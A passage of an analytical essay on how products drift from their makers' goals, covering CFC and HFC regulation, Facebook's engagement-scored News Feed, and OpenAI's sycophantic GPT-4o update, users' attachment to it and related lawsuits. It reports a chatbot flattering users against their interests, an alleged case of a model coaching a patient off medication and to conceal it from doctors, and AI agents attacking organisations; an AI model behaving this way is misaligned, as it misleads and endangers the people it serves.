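Manufacturers replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains, and some trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 1997 carmakers were rapidly adopting one of them, HFC-134a, for air conditioning, though some of their executives already worried about its long-term acceptability. CFCs also warm the climate, and the treaty has greatly reduced the warming they cause, so the switch was not a mistake. But demand for cooling kept growing, and the warming from HFCs became a problem in its own right as a result.

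In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, even though these gases do not harm the ozone layer. The Kigali Amendment commits countries to cutting HFC consumption by 80 per cent by 2047, according to KT Press's *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The 2022 assessment estimated that this would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that global HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Some manufacturers again supported the change. An American trade group for makers of air conditioners and refrigeration equipment joined 35 other industry and environmental organisations in asking the EPA to phase HFCs down, according to Courthouse News.

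### Conditions that made correction possible

People outside the industry could measure the harm. DuPont could dispute forecasts for years, but it was much harder to dispute an ozone loss that instruments had recorded and its own scientist had helped to assess.

The industry was also small enough to coordinate. Fewer than half a dozen producers dominated it, and they expected to profit from substitutes that smaller firms would struggle to make. Refrigerant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or air conditioner, so customers could absorb a higher price. Maxwell and Briscoe warn that climate change is harder to address in this respect, because the costs of preventing it fall heavily on particular groups.

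Substitutes for CFCs were necessary, but they cost more and achieved little until binding rules covered DuPont's competitors. The American limits on aerosols had reduced one use of CFCs and moved business to Europe. The treaty let DuPont give up CFCs without losing the market to its rivals.

Correction has been weaker where the rules have gaps. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that continuing emissions are now holding back the recovery. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, an especially strong greenhouse gas, also do not match the emissions countries report. Governments responded at their November 2026 meeting by encouraging countries to share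 data voluntarily and asking scientists for more analysis.

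## Facebook's News Feed: a measure of well-being becomes a limit on repairs

Facebook could choose how to measure its effect on users, whereas DuPont had no such choice with CFCs because outside scientists measured what they did to the ozone layer. In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a score that was supposed to reflect what was good for users. A little over two years later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was unwilling to repair a harmful side effect across the whole platform if the repair would noticeably lower MSI.

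The News Feed is the scrolling list of posts on Facebook. Software ranks the posts separately for each user. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, sells advertisers the attention the feed attracts. Advertising on Facebook and Instagram brought in nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020.

### Two reasons for one change

Until 2018, Facebook's product managers aimed to help people find relevant content. On 11 January that year, Zuckerberg announced that they would now aim to help people interact with friends and family, according to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018). He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He also said he expected time on Facebook to fall, along with some measures of engagement (actions such as commenting and sharing).

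In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, similarly described the aim as more "connecting with people" and less "consuming media in isolation".

Inside the company, staff gave a second reason, which was their fear that users might eventually leave. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz, drew on a large collection of internal documents. It reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. A team that studied the decline never fully explained it, but concluded that professional videos and articles were probably crowding out personal posts. In a training video, one employee said that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn people into zombies,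 and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

Zuckerberg's public announcement was compatible with the internal memos but incomplete. He predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook, and they did. The memos were mostly about comments and original posts, which Facebook hoped to revive. That unstated motive makes it much harder to tell whether Facebook's goal changed later.

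### How the score worked

Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points. A like earned one point. A reaction (such as a heart or an angry face) or a reshare without added text earned five. A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by factors that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Ignoring those factors, two posts might compare like this:

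| Interaction | Points each | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 likes = 200 | 10 likes = 10 |
| Long comments | 30 | None | 20 comments = 600 |
| **Total** | | **200** | **610** |

Post B scores three times as many points as Post A, although far fewer people responded to it. The 20 comments might come from friends consoling someone whose dog died, or from people insulting one another about immigration. The point system that Hagey and Horwitz describe did not distinguish between the two.

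Facebook also had to rank posts before a user had seen them, so it relied on predictions. In the announcement of the change, Mosseri explained that the software would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about, and place those higher. A simplified version of the calculation multiplies the chance of each response by its points:

expected score = (chance of a like × 1) + (chance of a long comment × 30)

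Suppose a user has a 50 per cent chance of liking a cousin's holiday photo and a 1 per cent chance of writing a long comment on it. The photo's expected score is (0.5 × 1) + (0.01 × 30) = 0.8. The same user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a political post and a 5 per cent chance of writing a long comment arguing with it, so that post scores (0.1 × 1) + (0.05 × 30) = 1.6. The post would appear above the photo even though the user is only one-fifth as likely to like it.

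Another part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post in someone's feed if the software predicted that other people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. A post could therefore rank higher because it was likely to start arguments among strangers.

### Publishers and parties adapt

The change worked as a business decision. In tests in August 2018, staff found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

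That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed post mocking white people that had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. If only one in ten of those comments had counted as significant, those alone would have earned 48,000 points before any multipliers, the same as 48,000 likes. Peretti said that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

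Political parties had adapted too. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had even changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

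Most of these witnesses had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a party that attacks its rivals may prefer to blame an algorithm. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. In Spain, a research firm found 43 per cent more insults and threats on political Facebook pages, but it started counting at the time of the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could account for much of the rise. Better evidence comes from Facebook's own data scientists, who agreed with the complaints. They found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and concluded that giving reshares so much weight made angry voices louder.

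### The repair that Zuckerberg would not extend

Staff proposed several repairs. In April 2019 one data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Others later focused on downstream MSI. In early tests, reducing its weight for posts about civic matters and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. The company was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

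Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to go further. In her April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that he was open to testing a broader version but did not think Facebook could apply it widely. She wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

The memo is Stepanov's account of a meeting, and Hagey and Horwitz do not report how large a loss counted as material. Even so, the condition explains which repairs Facebook could accept. If one change removed a tenth of false posts without affecting MSI, and another removed half of them but lowered MSI by 3 per cent, Facebook would launch the first and might well reject the second. Angry posts scored highly because they drew comments and reshares, so the repairs that suppressed them most effectively were also likely to lower MSI the most.

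MSI began as a proxy for interactions that were good for people. Economists and computer scientists often cite Goodhart's law in such cases, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. The publishers and parties fit that description well, like the schools in Winner's example that taught what the test could score. The April 2020 condition went further, because Zuckerberg treated a lower score as a reason not to act even after Facebook's own staff had told him that the measure was rewarding harmful posts. Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings can face the same choice when a model learns to please people instead of helping them.

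When a proxy becomes the goal, it also changes what engineers count as an error. A post that starts a furious argument among strangers is a ranking mistake if the target is good conversation between friends, but a success if the target is MSI. Making the predictions of MSI more accurate will only lead the ranking to promote more posts like it.

Facebook reconsidered part of this in August 2021, when it announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. Criticism over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, which some of the rioters had organised on the platform, had added to the pressure on the company. Facebook partly reversed course in January 2025,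 when Joel Kaplan, its policy chief, announced that it would again show more political content to people who seemed to want it, judging partly by what they liked and viewed.

Defending Meta, Backstrom argued that people will exploit any ranking system and that the company employs a team to find and limit the damage. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Stone's point is correct, but staff had made the narrower claim that the change rewarded outrage on Facebook itself.

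### Experiments during the 2020 election

Meta allowed academics to use its data to study a separate question, whether angrier feeds make people angrier. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues published two of the resulting experiments in 2023. Both ran for three months around the 2020 US presidential election, with users who had agreed to take part.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* describes an experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Some were randomly assigned a feed that showed the newest posts first, while the others kept the normal ranking. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes, including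 their hostility to the other party, did not change detectably.

The other experiment, *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News but Do Not Detectably Affect Beliefs or Opinions*, tested a change closer to the repairs that Facebook's staff had wanted. The researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of some users in a sample of about 23,000. Those users saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news afterwards. Again, the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation.

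Critics have since questioned the comparison between the chronological feed and the normal one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?*, pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency ranking changes around the election, so the normal feed contained less untrustworthy news than usual. Michael Wagner, the academic who observed the project independently, thought the research was rigorous but that Meta had too much control over what the researchers could study.

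A more basic limit in the MSI case is that the experiments changed what individual users saw while everyone else's feed stayed the same. A Polish party would still have had the same incentive to attack its opponents, because a few thousand altered American feeds would not affect how far its posts travelled. If MSI did harm by changing what publishers and parties chose to write, these experiments could not have detected it. They also lasted only three months, while people form political loyalties over years.

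The results still count against the strongest claims about Facebook, because removing reshares from people's feeds for three months did not make them noticeably less partisan. Switching off the ranking also exposed people to more untrustworthy content, which suggests it would be a poor repair.

### Lawsuits and the company's incentives

If Meta resisted repairs because they were bad for business, making harm expensive could change its decisions. Juries and courts have begun to make it pay for harm to children. These cases are not about MSI and don't show that it made politics angrier.

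In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent in designing their platforms. It held Meta 70 per cent responsible and awarded $6 million, half in punitive damages, to a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

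A day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about the risks to under-18s. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains the sum as 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each. In August the judge added $567 million to pay for treatment and other remedies. Meta has said it will appeal, and the state's attorney general expects the appeal to take months or years.

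According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026), the judge wrote that the purpose of Meta's platforms was "to optimize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers. But he concluded that he could not order changes to the algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplaying videos. Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he based this on the constitutional protection of speech and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

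Meta's settlement with a large group of states later in August does change the product. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., hidden like counts on minors' posts, and the option of a feed without personalised ranking. Only a parent can lift the time limits. An independent auditor will be able to report to the states, an outside check that Meta's own data scientists could not provide. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules, some terms become stricter and Meta pays more. DuPont had similarly wanted rules that bound its rivals.

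The money matters less than the headlines suggest, though it is no longer trivial. Spread over ten years, $17 billion is $1.7 billion a year, or just under 3 per cent of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. But roughly $10 billion in legal costs tied to the settlement helped cut Meta's operating income by 37 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, also cites Bloomberg figures showing about 9,800 injury cases pending against the four largest social media companies.

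The $25 billion penalty comes from a separate New Mexico case over Facebook's statements about privacy, misinformation, hate speech and divisive content. Of these cases, it is the closest to the subject of MSI. In *New Mexico’s $25 billion verdict against Meta is fundamentally about speech*, the free-speech organisation FIRE objects that such terms are too vague for a jury to decide whether the statements were false. Meta plans to appeal, which the attorney general estimates could take three or four years (Hendricks 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Even if the penalty stands, it punishes what Meta told people about its product, so the company could reduce the risk of such penalties by making fewer promises, without changing the feed.

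Liability has therefore given Meta stronger reasons to change what it builds for minors, but there is little sign that it has given the company similar reasons to change how Facebook ranks political posts for adults.

### Was engagement the goal from the start?

Three of the five questions have fairly clear answers. Facebook did not plan for parties and publishers to become more negative, and a former employee, James Barnes, said that the company did not understand how the change might backfire. Managers learned of the effect through surveys, complaints and internal research. There is also a specific decision, from April 2020.

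The original purpose is much less certain. If it was the one Zuckerberg announced, to make time on Facebook more valuable even if engagement fell somewhat, then the people who pursued it would hardly have endorsed protecting the score from repairs. By the endorsement test, the 2020 decision was then drift. If the purpose was to stop a decline in commenting and keep people from leaving, the decision served that purpose and was not drift.

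The evidence suggests that Facebook had mixed motives. Staff described reviving comments and original posts as a goal of the change, and the formula rewarded the amount of interaction from the beginning. But Facebook also made the exceptions for civic and health content and accepted a loss of time spent, which a company that cared only about selling attention would have been reluctant to do. Its managers probably believed in 2018 that what was good for users would also keep them on Facebook, so they did not have to choose between the two. In 2020 they did have to choose, and Zuckerberg chose engagement except on civic and health content, perhaps because it had been his priority all along.

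The same decline in comments and posts is also the best alternative explanation for the 2020 decision. The decline began before MSI existed, and a company that sells advertising would have worried about it whatever scoring system it used.

The January 2018 change is arguably a clearer example of a product altering its designers' goals. The feed had filled with professional video and people had started to post and comment less, so Facebook gave its product managers a new objective. The example is weakened by the fact that Facebook's own team never established why people were posting and commenting less. A record from 2017 or early 2018 of which aim came first would settle the question about the later refusal. The training video mentions both aims but does not rank them.

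## ChatGPT: users' attachment shapes the next model

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its chatbot ChatGPT that trial users liked but some of the company's own testers distrusted. It withdrew the version within days. OpenAI faced a harder problem in August, when it replaced its flattering model with a safer one and users who had grown attached to the old model demanded it back.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that wanted advanced AI to benefit humanity, and it released ChatGPT in late 2022 as a demonstration. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the product's popularity then changed the company. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people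 used it, which was controversial because researchers did not see why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI had also hired thousands of people, many from companies that compete for users' attention.

### How users' ratings enter training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of writing, and then train it on examples of good answers. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* scores each answer, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules, and whether users like them.

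Users can rate any ChatGPT answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. During training, a model writes new answers that nobody has rated, so developers usually train a second model on past ratings to predict how people would rate them.

The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. One user mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. Suppose the model writes two answers, and training combines a score for quality with a score for how much users would like it. These numbers are invented:

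| Answer | Quality | User approval | Total if approval counts for 10% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the café would probably fail | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Says the idea has potential | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Training strengthens the honest answer at 10 per cent and the flattering one at 40 per cent, although neither answer has changed. If training strengthens flattering answers across millions of prompts, the model learns *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or their interests.

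OpenAI also learned from users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Unnamed people involved in training told the newspaper that these choices were a large part of why people liked GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users in early 2025. Early versions that relied heavily on such choices did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning.

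### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. It combined several changes, one of which added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. Each change had looked useful when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, and the results mostly looked good. None of the tests measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior, discouraged it. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who were assigned to talk to the model and judge how it came across, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI later wrote that launching "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model" was the wrong decision.

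Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a less flattering account. Four of them, all unnamed, said that trial users had been more likely to return daily to this version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. The employees describe managers overruling a specific warning, while OpenAI describes them discounting a vague unease.

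Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them absurdly. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That version had a milder form of the same problem. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not restore an even earlier version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

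The update was an error in the sense used here, because it moved the model away from a target that the Model Spec had already set, and OpenAI corrected it. The decision to launch is better evidence of the company's priorities, because OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than the testers' judgement when the two conflicted.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if trial users liked it, the reverse of the condition Zuckerberg had set for repairs to the News Feed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is an improvement, but it may not catch dependence, because a person who relies on a chatbot for constant reassurance could be satisfied with it for years.

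### Experiments on flattery and heavy use

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon (2026), tested whether people prefer a flattering chatbot. The researchers first measured how often 11 models took the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. One of the models was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so sycophancy was not confined to the April update.

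The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o. These are the differences in average ratings:

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic |
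|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Trust in the chatbot | 8–9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

People gave better ratings to the chatbot that made them less willing to repair a relationship. Cheng and colleagues argue that a developer who trained on such ratings would tend to make the next model more sycophantic. They did not train a model on the ratings to test this, and they recorded what people said about using the chatbot again without tracking whether they did.

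The comparison was also unusually stark. According to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would probably rather talk to the first, but that doesn't show they would prefer it to a tactful adviser who saw both sides. The experiments had no neutral version, and the researchers found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval.

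*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which researchers asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). People who spent more time with the chatbot finished the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores.

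This is a correlation, because the participants chose how long to talk. Someone going through a bad month might both use ChatGPT more and feel lonelier. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one made people lonelier on average. Emotional dependence was low to begin with, at about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper that also analysed data from ChatGPT itself, found signs of dependence among the heaviest users, such as the top tenth, while most people used the chatbot in a fairly neutral or practical way.

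One result bears directly on design because the researchers randomly assigned which version people used. People with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Some of the gap between voice and text may reflect the pace of speech, but the two voices differed mainly in how professional or expressive they were. A company that judged versions by time spent would have picked the engaging voice.

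Heavy use may also distort the feedback. The most active participant spent almost 28 minutes a day with the chatbot, about five times the average, giving them far more chances to rate its answers. If a developer counts every rating equally, the people most attached to the current model could have the most influence over the next one. OpenAI has not published enough about how it weighs ratings for outsiders to tell whether this happens.

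### A safer model and a protest

In March 2025, before the April update, Altman and other executives began receiving strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this put the behaviour "on our radar". Their newspaper later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how often the chatbot causes a crisis, but they gave OpenAI a strong reason to change it.

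GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August, validated users less and was more likely to challenge delusions. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose lab compared the two models, said that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15 per cent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people.

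Many users hated the change. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some who had built their work around the older models and found their routines broken. Others felt they had lost a companion, including one who wrote that GPT-4o had helped them "through anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life". Three days after the launch, Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

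OpenAI also changed its later models. In its later notice about retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users preferred the old model's "conversational style and warmth", and that this feedback "directly shaped GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2". Users gained settings for warmth and enthusiasm and a choice of personalities. Designers rarely state so plainly that people's reactions to one version shaped the character of the next.

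### Code Orange

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. This account comes from four unnamed employees who had access to the company's Slack.

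OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, said the company pays attention to whether people return because it shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The return rate is therefore a proxy for usefulness. It works well for someone who wants help with spreadsheets, but it is a poor measure when people come back because they can't cope without ChatGPT.

Competition alone could explain the 5 per cent goal. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by the third-quarter results. In December Altman announced a "code red" and postponed projects such as advertising so that staff could concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI had declared similar emergencies over other rivals, including the Chinese company DeepSeek. But competition does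 not explain why managers thought that a safer model was failing to connect, because to think that they needed to have seen how users responded to it.

The changes that OpenAI made over the following months did not all go in one direction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list these among others:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 gets better at recognising distress and suggesting crisis services | More protective |
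| 27 October 2025 | Model Spec discourages language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance | More protective |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 becomes more conversational | Warmer |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 becomes "more measured and grounded" | Cooler |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 gives fewer unnecessary caveats, in response to feedback | Closer to users' requests |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 uses fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" | Less pressure to keep chatting |
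| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 becomes more natural in everyday conversation | Warmer |

The March change to teasers is evidence that OpenAI did not want to prolong conversations above all else, since such phrases presumably encourage people to continue. A rule in the Model Spec is weaker evidence of this, because the April update broke an existing rule.

### Retirement and lawsuits

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could use it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers, who had to select it themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that about 100,000 people used it each day, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million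 daily users. The New York Times had reported hundreds of millions, so the number may have been several times higher.

Users protested again, sending thousands of messages about GPT-4o during a live podcast with Altman. He said on the podcast that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". Some users tried to build their own copies of the model through the version that OpenAI still sells to software developers. This time OpenAI went ahead, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model left ChatGPT on the planned date.

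Lawsuits have since given the company another reason for caution. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. In October 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that eight states have sued over alleged harm to users, including teenagers.

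A suit filed on 27 October bears most closely on OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. She took her last dose around 10 February and died two days later, the day before OpenAI retired the model. If those dates are right, she followed the plan in January and February 2026, when GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT only because OpenAI had restored it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* notes that OpenAI has yet to answer in court and that the allegations are unproven. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved a discontinued model.

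### Answering customers or changing the goal

Users' attachment arguably changed what OpenAI was trying to build. Nobody planned the attachment, and it reached the company through ratings, emails, Reddit posts and usage figures. Evidence from OpenAI and Altman themselves indicates that it led the company to restore GPT-4o and give its successors a warmer personality. OpenAI also relaxed a restriction from 2021, when it barred developers from using its models for adult content after a dispute over Replika, an app whose users were falling in love with chatbots that ran on OpenAI's technology. In October 2025 Altman said that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and in January 2026 OpenAI was still working on a version for adults.

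The more ordinary explanation is that customers found the product cold and OpenAI made it friendlier. Many of them had practical complaints. OpenAI also added safeguards during the same months and later retired GPT-4o against the wishes of its most devoted users, which would be odd if their attachment had come to determine the company's goals. But by then it had built much of what they liked about GPT-4o into the models that replaced it.

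Warmth is different from flattery, since a model can be kind while telling someone they are wrong. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the content of replies. A friendly tone made no significant difference to whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends, while sycophantic content made a large difference. OpenAI could therefore have given users the tone they missed without bringing back the harm. But the participants read only one reply, whereas people grew attached to GPT-4o over months, and tone may matter more for dependence than for judgement.

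The evidence that attachment changed OpenAI's incentives is stronger than the evidence that it changed the company's goals. OpenAI was tracking how often people returned two years before the strange emails of March 2025, so its wish to keep users did not come from their attachment. Attachment did increase the commercial risk of making the model safer, because a less warm version now upset paying customers while Google was gaining ground. Yet OpenAI's beliefs shifted toward caution as it learned how people used ChatGPT, much as DuPont changed its mind about CFCs. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than a year earlier, and that it had to treat this use with great care.

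The endorsement test has no single result because OpenAI's early staff disagreed. During the Replika dispute, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought it was risky to let vulnerable people rely on the company's models. Others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. Both groups might have accepted a friendlier ChatGPT with good safeguards. But Krueger, at least, would probably have rejected a target for more daily users set months after OpenAI's own study had linked heavy use to loneliness. She told the New York Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

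## AI companies' safety pledges: success and rivalry rewrite the promise

OpenAI argued about ChatGPT's personality mostly in private, but it has made public promises about safety. So has Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the chatbot Claude. Before they had much to lose, both companies wrote down what they would do if safety conflicted with making money or keeping up with rivals. Both have since weakened those promises. In 2026 both also slowed down for a while after their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) attacked real organisations.

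### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors had committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction over the next few years. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that wording the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it from OpenAI's website. OpenAI still has the announcement online under its original date, but the word "safely" is gone from the end of that sentence, with no note of the edit.

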